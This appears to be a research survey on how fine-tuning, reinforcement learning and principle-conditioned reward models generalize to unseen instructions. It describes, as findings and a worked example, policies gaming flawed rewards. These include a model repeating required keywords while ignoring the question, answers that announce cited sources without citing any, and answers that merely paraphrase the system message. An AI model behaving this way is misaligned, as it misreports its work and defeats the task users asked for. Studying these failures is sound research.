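Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already sometimes produces. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with relabeled numbers, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. Results improved substantially if the earlier supervised data had included problems with two linked parts, but did not improve if it had included none, even though the model could solve each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

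The models' different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan's model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, and it had probably seen nested functions in ordinary computer code, so reinforcement learning had successful attempts to reward. Krishnamurthy's model moved directly from separate parts to chains of at least three, and may rarely have succeeded.

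Abdulsalam and colleagues raised the same concern about Yuan's pretrained model and tested it in their own model. They varied how often the relevant steps followed one another in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning produced many merged steps only if the model had seen the steps in sustained chains, not if it had seen them equally often but scattered through the data.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, attribute the ability to combine operations almost entirely to supervised data. Their models write programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. After reinforcement learning, a model that had previously seen only one-operation programs had a 0% success rate on two-operation problems. When the model was first trained on supervised examples of two-operation programs, reinforcement learning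 added only 2.1 percentage points to the success rate with 64 attempts per problem, and nothing with 256 or more.

The quality of those supervised examples made a large difference. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is itself a basic operation, so a model can learn this example without combining anything. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of two-operation problems after training on examples without such shortcuts, but 0.6% after training on examples with them. When Ma and Anand kept the number of examples at 100 and replaced more and more of those without shortcuts with ones that had them, success fell from 14.7% to 3.6%. Composition equivalence, which had inflated the test scores in Pruthi's experiments, weakened the training here.

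Comparisons under a combined directive can have the same flaw. Suppose the directive is "be brief and write for a child" and the winning answer is short and simple. If the losing answer is long and technical, a model can choose correctly by considering only one of the two requirements. If the losing answer is short and technical, the model has to consider the audience, and if it is long and simple, the model has to consider the length. A dataset needs both of these last two comparisons to teach the model that both requirements matter.

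## Fine-tuning experiments on unseen constraints and changed rules

A model can also learn to skip an instruction that never changes. If every training prompt says that the word "Up" moves the player up, the model gains nothing by reading that sentence and can memorize the word instead. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested what such a model does when the sentence changes.

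The experiments used two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on two games. In Sokoban, a player on a grid pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The models learned to copy an expert's moves on a 6-by-6 grid with one box, where the moves were always named "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right". The test prompts renamed the moves 1 to 4, A to D, or arbitrary symbols such as * and &. In the other game, the player writes a formula that makes 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king always counted as 10 in training, and the test prompts gave them other values, such as 5 or 7. Every prompt stated the current rules.

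Qwen solved 98% of the Sokoban puzzles and Llama 92% with the original names, but neither solved any with the new names. Early in training, both models had mostly answered with the names the prompt specified, but fine-tuning soon taught them to disregard that rule.

### The fake environment

A model may score zero because the unfamiliar prompt makes it play badly, or because it plays well but writes "Up" where the prompt asks for "1". To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment", in which the prompt states the new rules but the scoring accepts only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of the Sokoban puzzles in this environment and Llama 90%, so both were playing almost as well as before but still following the old rules.

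Llama did the same in the card game. It made 24 in 71% of ordinary hands. When the prompt changed the face cards to 5 or 7, it made 24 in none of the hands under the new values but in 68% under the old ones. Qwen instead succeeded in about a quarter of hands under the new values and only 1% under the old ones, so the old rule doesn't explain its failures.

### Varying the rules in training

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the unchanging prompt, so they varied it. In Sokoban, they named the four moves with random words in each training example and defined those words in the prompt. Almost every example therefore had its own set of names, which made far more sets than the few hundred rules that small models needed. They also tried training on written reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives success rates in percent.

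| Model and training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | New names, old scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Qwen, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| Qwen, written reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen, both | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |
| Llama, answers only | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
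| Llama, varied names | 91 | 89 | 91 | 85 | 0 |
| Llama, written reasoning | 99 | 32 | 43 | 21 | 32 |
| Llama, both | 99 | 95 | 95 | 99 | 0 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 43 | 18 | 28 | 10 | 0 |

Varied names were enough for this test, but varied card values only partly solved the other. Training on prompts that gave face cards several values, such as 8 or 9, raised Llama's success rate from 0% to 64% when face cards were worth 5. When they were worth 12, it reached only 10%. No card in training had been worth more than 10, so the models had to calculate with a number they hadn't practised as well as follow a new rule. Written reasoning raised the success rate for face cards worth 12 to 83%, and combining it with varied values raised the rate to 90%.

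These are favourable conditions, because the prompts fully define the new rules, unlike a directive such as "be thorough". Lin and colleagues chose the version of each model with the highest average score on the reported tests, excluding the fake environment. This probably makes all the results look a little better than they would on fresh tests.

### Whether supervised training memorizes

The study replied to Chu and colleagues (2025), who had compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Lin and colleagues reproduced SFT's failure on changed rules, but their results with varied prompts show that it need not fail.

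When trained on rules that never varied, Qwen solved 55% to 76% of the renamed puzzles after reinforcement learning and none after supervised training on bare answers. Much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may come from reasoning before answering, because those runs also used written reasoning, and supervised training on written reasoning reached 22% to 80% with the same rules. None of the runs combined reinforcement learning with varied rules.

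Lin and colleagues also tested whether penalizing drift from the original model preserves the ability to follow new rules, as it might in preference training. At its strongest setting, a penalty on changes in the output probabilities raised Llama's success with the symbols from 0% to 77% but lowered its success with the original names from 92% to 78%. The same penalty did almost nothing for Qwen, which solved 1% of the puzzles with letters and none with numbers or symbols. The published results for the two weaker settings are identical for both models, apparently by mistake. Penalizing changes in the weights helped both models, though much less than varying the names did. A drift penalty may therefore preserve some ability to follow new rules, but not reliably.

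### From 29 training constraints to 58 test constraints

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of instructions than renamed moves, which are new values for one familiar rule. Each instruction was a constraint that a short program can check. They wrote 29 new constraints for training and 58 for a test called IFBench, on which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% at the time. They also used IFEval, an older benchmark with 25 constraints that many developers had already trained for.

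The main experiment started from Tülu 3 DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through supervised and preference training. The model then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, answering prompts with one or more constraints and earning a reward for each constraint it met. The training constraints included the 25 from IFEval. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench.

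The paper's text gives the final IFBench score as 45.9 and a Qwen model's score as 54.7, while its tables give 44.6 and 53.7. The text also measures the improvement from 82.4 and 28.9, which are the scores of the finished Tülu 3, after one more stage of training than the model in this experiment had.

A gain of 19 points on unseen constraints is substantial, but comparing the two lists of constraints shows that some are much newer than others.

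| Closest training constraint | Test constraint | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given place in a given sentence | The same, in almost the same words | Almost nothing |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least 10 palindromes of five or more letters | The values |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions | The unit |
| None | Alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables | The kind of constraint |

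The published scores cover broad categories, so they can't be used to separate these cases. The score for word constraints, which include the first two test constraints in the table and the last, rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Scores rose from 13.3 to 36.7 for sentence constraints, from 35.2 to 64.3 for format constraints, and only from 45.3 to 53.1 for counting constraints.

Written reasoning seems to help here too. A Qwen model trained directly from its pretrained version, with a prompt that asked it to reason first, scored 53.7 on IFBench. The version that had already learned to follow instructions scored 45.9, although it did slightly better on IFEval. The first model had received no other training as an assistant, so it was hardly usable for anything else and scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general answer quality.

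### New combinations, values and categories

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training set to see which kinds of coverage mattered. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than a limit of three, even though the test prompts had at most three constraints on IFEval and two on IFBench.

One experiment tested new values by training a model on values outside the test range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test limits ran from 1 to 20. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did about as well as the one trained on the test range, and often better. So a developer who doesn't know which limits users will set loses little by training on a broad range.

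Another experiment removed one category of constraints at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter case or format constraints hardly changed it. The starting model already scored 94.2 on IFEval's format constraints, compared with 68.6 on length constraints, so it had little room to improve on format. The result is therefore only weak evidence that training on other constraints carries over to format.

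Adding more of IFEval's own constraints to the 29 new ones kept raising the IFEval score but had much less effect on the unseen constraints in IFBench. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports a related result from supervised training. Selecting a small, high-quality subset of the data improved other abilities, but the full dataset did better on IFEval. The researchers infer that following instructions depends more on coverage than on quality, though the full dataset's larger size may explain part of the difference.

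### DPO against GRPO on the same prompts

The experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues most relevant to preference training compares DPO with GRPO. For DPO, they collected answers from five other models and checked them with a program. In each pair, the preferred answer met every constraint in the prompt and the rejected answer missed at least one. GRPO used the same 31,751 prompts, but the model being trained wrote its own answers.

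| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | None | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, but its lead was much larger on familiar constraints than on unseen ones. On IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, it led by 9 or 10 points, depending on the starting model. On IFBench, which tests unseen ones, it led by 3.4 points from the first starting model and 1.3 from the second. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a lead of 1.3 points is about four prompts and could easily be chance. A further round of DPO lowered the second model's score on familiar constraints but raised its score on unseen ones by nearly 4 points. These results don't show that training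 on preference pairs generalizes much worse than reinforcement learning.

The design may also have limited DPO's performance. These DPO pairs contain other models' mistakes, whereas GRPO corrects the model's own. The five models met every constraint at rates ranging from 6% for a small Llama model to 26% for a large Qwen model, so the preferred responses came disproportionately from the Qwen model. DPO could therefore lower its loss partly by favoring that model's style, regardless of the constraint. Contrast pairs would prevent this, and the checking programs could find them automatically, but Pyatkin and colleagues did not try this.

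The choice of prompts may matter more than the method. Both methods used only prompts for which at least one of the five models had met every constraint. Of the prompts that models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five. GRPO scored 30.6 on IFBench with these prompts, compared with 44.6 in the main experiment, which started from the same model.

### Following the constraint at the expense of the task

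Reinforcement learning on constraints lowered the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points. One prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices to maximize profit, and required the answer to include words such as "call" and "shoulder". The model repeated the required words over and over and ignored the flower shop.

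The reward had depended only on meeting constraints, so Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model to score the answer as a whole. Suppose a prompt has one constraint, worth 1 point. An answer that meets it gets another point if the reward model scores it above a threshold, and loses half a point otherwise. A good answer that meets the constraint scores 2, a string of keywords that meets it scores 0.5, and a good answer that misses it scores 0. The string of keywords still beats the good answer that misses the constraint, but it no longer gets the full reward.

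With this change, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but IFEval reached only 86.1 and IFBench only 30. Most of the improvement on unseen constraints had disappeared. The run was fairly short and sampled fewer answers per prompt, so the new reward may not account for the whole decline.

Constraints can interfere with a task even without such training. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), adding constraints to a request made models worse at the task, while rewording the request to the same length without constraints had a negligible effect. This effect varies by task, however. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) added up to six style rules to programming problems, and the share of programs that worked stayed roughly the same.

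### Constraints that code cannot check

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of check to compute the reward in reinforcement learning. Code checked length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judged everything else, such as style and content. Each check gave a 0 or a 1, and the reward was the average score. The training set had 22,000 instructions with about six constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints needed the judge.

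Training raised the supervised version of Tülu 3 from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval and from 63 to 72 on CFBench, which covers a broader range of constraints. SysBench, which tests whether models follow system messages, is the benchmark closest to directives. The score there rose from 33.2 to 54.7, although the training data had no examples built around system messages.

Removing the judge, so that only code gave rewards, lowered the CFBench score to 59, below the model's starting score. Training on constraints that code can check did not carry over to other constraints. General answer quality did not suffer as it had for Pyatkin and colleagues. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, though it started much lower than theirs, and a second model's score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

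The judge, QwQ-32B, was unreliable. In an earlier test by Peng and colleagues, it picked the better of two answers 48.1% of the time when the worse one violated only a constraint on style or content. A noisy reward can evidently still be useful for training, but noise is a bigger problem in a test. When Harada and colleagues gave models five instructions at once, GPT-4o judged that 81.5% of answers followed them all, while a program found that only 57.4% did.

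### Many directives at once

A system message often has dozens of directives. If a model follows each one with probability $q$, and its failures are independent, the probability that it follows all $k$ is

$$P(\text{all } k) = q^k.$$

With $q = 0.95$, this is about 60% for ten directives and 8% for fifty. The true figures could be lower if directives interfere with one another, which reduces $q$ as their number grows, or higher if failures cluster in the same difficult prompts, which leaves more prompts with no failures.

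Harada and colleagues tested the formula directly. They gave models the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, and used a program to check whether each instruction was followed. When they predicted how often a model would follow all ten instructions by multiplying the success rates for instructions given alone, they were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead used each instruction's success rate when given with nine others, the error was 2 points. So the failures were close to independent, but each instruction was harder to follow when given with others. In their programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept within a line-length limit 99% of the time when it was the only style rule and 20% of the time when there were five others.

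*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) also found little connection between failures on different constraints. The average correlation was 0.06 for constraints on unrelated features of the answer and 0.11 for related ones, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. Pairs of numerical constraints had a higher average correlation of 0.28. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number.

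Clustering was much stronger in *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark with harder and more varied tasks. On average, 33.5% of models solved a task with one constraint, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. If success on each constraint were independent, the rates for two and three would be $0.335^2 \approx 11\%$ and $0.335^3 \approx 4\%$. The researchers attribute the difference to some tasks being hard whatever the constraint. Suppose a model follows any constraint 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, and half the tasks are easy. Its average is 50% for one constraint and $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41\%$ for two, rather than the 25% expected from squaring the average.

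With longer lists, interference between rules seems to cause most failures. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules, such as a required number of paragraphs, appeared in every prompt, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. If it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with 10 rules, it would have followed every rule in 77% of essays with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The other four models also scored close to zero with 80 rules.

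Scores are better when each instruction is counted separately. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored reports that 24 model configurations had written with up to 500 required keywords. At 500, the models included between 7% and 69% of them. But when every instruction matters, even a modest decline per instruction makes it much less likely that a model will follow them all. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B followed each instruction fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten. If success on each instruction is independent, the chance of following all ten would be 28% at a steady 88% rate, but is less than 2% at 66%.

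A test of new combinations therefore needs a control for length. If a model follows each of ten directives alone but fails when they appear together, it may be failing because the combination is new or because the list is too long. Testing the model on a familiar combination of ten directives would separate the two explanations.

### Directives that reverse trained habits

A single instruction can also be difficult to follow if it goes against a model's training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests this with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, which reverse conventions common in training data. One prompt asks for ten fitness tips, without using a list or separate paragraphs. Another gives the model ten easy questions and tells it to get exactly five right.

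The table gives scores in percent on the English questions, overall and for three of the eight types. The scores date from September 2025, so they don't cover the current generation of models.

| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 76 | 83 | 68 | 79 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 74 | 84 | 73 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 76 | 57 | 86 |
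| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67 | 80 | 47 | 90 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54 | 80 | 58 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 40 | 85 | 22 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 72 | 30 | 0 |

Models that followed ordinary constraints well did not always follow reversed ones well. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B ranked 5th among the tested models on IFEval but 15th on this benchmark. Models that reason before answering generally did better, and switching reasoning off lowered the scores of several Qwen3 models. But reasoning did not help with every type of question. On questions with a hidden flaw, such as a multiple-choice problem with no correct option, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 6% and the instruct version 35%. These questions require the model to detect the flaw without being told to look for it, and they contain no directive to reverse a habit, so the overall score measures more than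 the ability to follow unusual directives.

*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to "cognitive inertia" from supervised fine-tuning. This is plausible, but the study didn't control what the models had trained on, whereas Lin and colleagues did. A model may also fail for lack of ability. For example, a model told to answer exactly five of ten questions correctly has to keep count. Scoring the failures by the usual standard, as in the fake environment, would help to separate the two causes. If all ten answers are correct, the model probably followed its habit, while four or six correct answers suggest that it tried to follow the directive and lost count.

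## Reward models and policies conditioned on written principles

In reinforcement learning with a reward model, the policy receives the instruction before writing a response, and the reward model receives it before scoring that response. Either model can mishandle a novel instruction, and the policy also learns from the reward model's mistakes.

### How a scoring error becomes a training target

Suppose the novel directive is "cite a source for every claim". Before training, 30% of the model's answers follow it and 65% ignore it. The other 5% announce that every claim has a source but cite nothing. The reward model gives 2 points to answers that follow the directive, 0 to those that ignore it, and 3 to those that only announce sources. This error is easy to miss in a test, because the reward model picks the right answer in 93% of random pairs in which only one answer follows the directive.

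Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from a closed-form solution that multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the reward change the probabilities more.

| | Follows the directive | Ignores it | Only announces it |
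|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 44% | 2% | 54% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Mild training nearly doubles the share of good answers, but strong training replaces them with empty announcements. Selecting answers without further training has the same problem. If the model writes 64 answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one contains the empty announcement, and the reward model will then pick such an answer as the best.

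Lee and colleagues encountered a similar error when they tried reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on system messages. The reward model rewarded answers that only paraphrased the system message. They prevented this by training it further on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness. Such comparisons seldom depend on a directive, so this remedy could also make the reward model less sensitive to directives.

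Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that a reward model used for training must generalize well in the worst case, not just on average. Otherwise, the answering model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Training the answering model on contrasting system messages

Lee and colleagues' Janus models were an early large-scale attempt to train a policy to follow directives it had not seen in training. The researchers collected about 66,000 instructions, and for each one GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages and an answer suited to each message. Each comparison pairs a preferred answer, written for the given system message, with a rejected answer written for one of the other two.

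The same model wrote both answers, and each suits some directive, so the losing answer is not usually worse in general. A model that ignores the system message therefore has little basis for predicting the winner on a new instruction. But these comparisons are weaker than full contrast pairs, because the dataset has only one comparison per instruction and never includes the same two answers with the verdict reversed. A model trained on them could in principle memorize the winners.

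Human annotators found that 23.7% of the test set's reference answers did what the user asked but did not follow the system message. GPT-4 Turbo had written these answers in much the same way as the training answers. If the training answers had a similar flaw, many of the winners were poor examples of following a directive.

Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on unseen system messages. GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the four parts of the message.

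| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 4.10 |
| Janus, supervised training | 4.17 |
| Janus, with DPO | 4.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 |

Human judges rated Janus's answers as good as or better than Mistral Instruct's in 75.2% of cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 72.4%, and GPT-4's in 66.4%. The paper's introduction gives slightly different numbers, with the last at 57.9%, against GPT-4 Turbo.

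Almost half of the improvement came from training on the tailored answers alone and has nothing to do with following directives. Without system messages, training on generally helpful answers gave a score of 3.88, and training on the tailored answers gave 4.01. Adding the messages raised the score to 4.17. When the researchers removed the system messages from the test prompts, Janus's score fell only slightly, even though the judge still scored its answers against those messages. Many answers must have scored well because they were detailed and well written. A better test would score each answer under all three system messages for its instruction and check that it scores highest under the one it was written for.

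More directives also made little difference at this scale. A version trained on a third of the data scored 4.14, so tripling the data added only 0.03. Either the smaller set already covered the test messages well, or the base model had learned most of what it needed from earlier text.

All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Lee and colleagues evaluated their reward model only by having it choose the best of 64 answers, which raised the average score from 4.14 to 4.28. Later studies directly tested whether a reward model can apply an unfamiliar principle.

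### Training the reward model to follow a principle

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) defines the task of a principle-following reward model. The model receives a principle $P$, a prompt $Q$ and candidate answers $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and gives each answer a score $S(P, Q, X_i)$ for how well it follows the principle. The principle can be any written standard, including several criteria in order of priority.

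The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for a test called RABench. One principle is to favor "clear, concise language without any jargons". For each test principle and prompt, ten language models wrote answers meant to follow the principle. Four other models (versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini) then scored the answers, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking that enough of these judges supported. Two people checked each test ranking, and the researchers kept only the 1,002 that both accepted. The training set had about 4,000 rankings, which nobody checked by hand.

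Yu and colleagues trained the reward model from Qwen3-8B with GRPO. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks all the answers. The reward it receives during training depends mostly on agreement with the judges, and large mistakes lower that reward more than small ones. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two answers lowers the reward more than swapping the bottom two.

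| Model | Pairs ranked correctly on RABench |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything, without reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything, without principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything, with supervised training instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

A gain of more than 10 points on unseen principles is good evidence that training helps. Training also makes a small model almost as accurate as GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 had an advantage as one of the four judges. RewardAnything learned from the same judges' consensus, so its score partly measures how well it reproduces their preferences.

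The version with supervised training did worse than the untrained model, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it memorized its examples. Lin and colleagues found similar failures in games with fixed rules. Yu and colleagues varied the principles, so variety alone did not prevent the problem.

The version without principles still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so more than half of RewardAnything's lead over guessing could be achieved without the principle. This is probably because all ten models tried to follow the same principle, so the losing answer was often just a weaker attempt. In the Janus data, by contrast, the losing answer was written for a different directive.

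### Principles extracted from human feedback

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew their principles from human feedback instead of writing a list. Their dataset contained short explanations from more than 7,000 annotators of what was good or bad about an answer. A language model turned each explanation into principles, each with a verdict, such as "code readability: no". The researchers kept a principle only if the other annotators of the same answer had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 labels.

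The reward model learns to predict "yes" or "no" for a given answer and principle. Its score is

$$r = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

so a 90% probability of "yes" gives a score of about 2.2, and 50% gives 0. This format needs no second answer for comparison.

The 33,000 labels contain 1,414 distinct principles, or about 23 labels per principle. The number of distinct standards is probably smaller, because annotators may use "correctness", "accuracy" and "accuracy of information" to mean much the same thing. More than half the principles are single words, such as "clarity". The data is therefore much less varied than the Janus system messages, which each combine several detailed preferences, but it comes from human judgements.

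To test the model, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs of answers with human judgments on seven principles. Their reward model chose correctly on 91.6% of the pairs. An ordinary reward model, trained on similar data and given no principle, reached 89.5%. The difference is about ten pairs, so the benchmark gives little information about whether a model uses the principle.

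RewardAnything scored 73.5% on PrincipleBench, partly because of a stricter scoring rule. A model that compares answers side by side had to pick the better answer in both orders to be counted correct. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, but 62.6% in both orders. A reward model whose choices depend on answer order would give the answering model a noisy signal even if it interpreted every principle correctly.

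The JudgeBench results also suggest that a principle can affect scores in ways unrelated to its meaning. Wang and colleagues used the principle "ethical compliance" for reasoning questions, and their model chose correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% with "accuracy of information". The difference could be due to chance, but a model that applied both phrases in their ordinary sense should have done better with the one about accuracy.

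### Principles that the reward model writes itself

A directive such as "be thorough" leaves the reward model to decide what counts as thorough. One possible solution is for the model to write more specific principles before scoring. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this at DeepSeek with two existing models. They compared scoring without principles, with principles the model wrote itself, and with filtered principles. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers with them, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the correct verdict. The table gives accuracy in percent on two sets of comparisons.

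| Model and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles barely changed the results, except for Gemma on Chat Hard, where they added about 5 points. Filtered principles helped in every case. But the filter used the correct verdicts for the same test examples, so some of those principles may have helped by favoring the right answer. A user who writes a principle before seeing the answers can't expect the same benefit.

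Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a reward model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, to write principles and apply them. It averaged 69.9% across their benchmarks, compared with 67.5% without writing principles. Averaging its scores over 32 attempts, each with newly written principles, raised the result to 71.0%. Using a second model to discard unreliable attempts raised it to 72.8%.

These results show that a model can learn to write useful principles for a particular request, but not that it can follow principles written by someone else. Each comparison in the benchmarks has one fixed preferred response, so the model only has to work out the usual standard for a good answer. An instruction may call for a different standard.

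### What reward models learn by default

Clymer and colleagues tested whether an ordinary reward model learns to judge how well an answer follows instructions or learns to judge something that usually coincides with it. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model.

In one of the stronger results, the model trained on Python problems and then correctly judged answers to American history questions in 87% of the cases it was estimated to be capable of judging. A natural explanation is that it had learned a general idea of following instructions.

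Other tests were designed to distinguish following instructions from giving a normal, helpful answer. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, the reward model favored the correct one. It also favored disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Clymer and colleagues concluded that reward models don't learn to evaluate instruction-following by default. Larger models did better when the subject changed broadly, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule.

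The reward model's choices resembled those of a much simpler rule that picks the answer that is more predictable under the original language model. The two agreed on 70% of test examples, while the reward model was correct on only 66%. The reward model's final layer starts with random weights, so it has no built-in preference for predictable text. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in the original training text may be easier to learn during fine-tuning, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

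They also tried methods that use the model's internal representations. The most successful, mass mean shift, takes the average internal activity for good answers and for bad ones and finds the direction from one average to the other. It then scores a new answer by how closely its activity matches that direction. The measure of success was

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is accuracy on the new data, $Z$ is the accuracy of the simple rule and $T$ is an estimate of the best accuracy the model could reach. On the 15 shifts chosen for the final benchmark, a method that always reached this best accuracy would score 48%. Mass mean shift scored 12% and ordinary fine-tuning 4%. Even mass mean shift was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts, so the direction it found often had little to do with following instructions.

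### Whether later results overturn the GENIES finding

More recent reward models still have some of these biases. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), the scores of a standard reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B correlated strongly with length, and less strongly with tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A new training method, PRISM, brought all three correlations close to zero.

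When a reward model is conditioned on directives, removing its sensitivity to features such as length is not always desirable. *DynaCF* (2026) measures bias by rewriting the preferred answer to neutralize features such as formatting, verbosity or tone, then checking whether the reward model changes its choice. A change would be a fault under the directive "be accurate", but a reward model given "be brief" should respond to verbosity, and could not apply that directive if it had learned to ignore length.

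*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their choices when the user's preference changes. The benchmark has 1,097 instances based on tasks in conversation, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a separate prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best of the four. In one instance, a terse, formal answer about armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt has two paraphrases.

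Since every answer is preferred under one prompt and rejected under the others, a reward model that ignores the stated preference would get exactly half the pairs right and pick the best of four answers a quarter of the time. It would still be perfectly consistent across paraphrases.

| Reward model | Pairs correct | Best of four correct | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
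| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranking all four answers | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| One that ignores the preference | 50% | 25% | 100% |

None of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested picked the right answer out of four more than half the time. The large Qwen model was about as accurate as the much smaller Skywork model, but rewording the prompt usually changed the Qwen model's ranking of the answers. During training, such a model could reward different answers for "be brief" and "keep it short".

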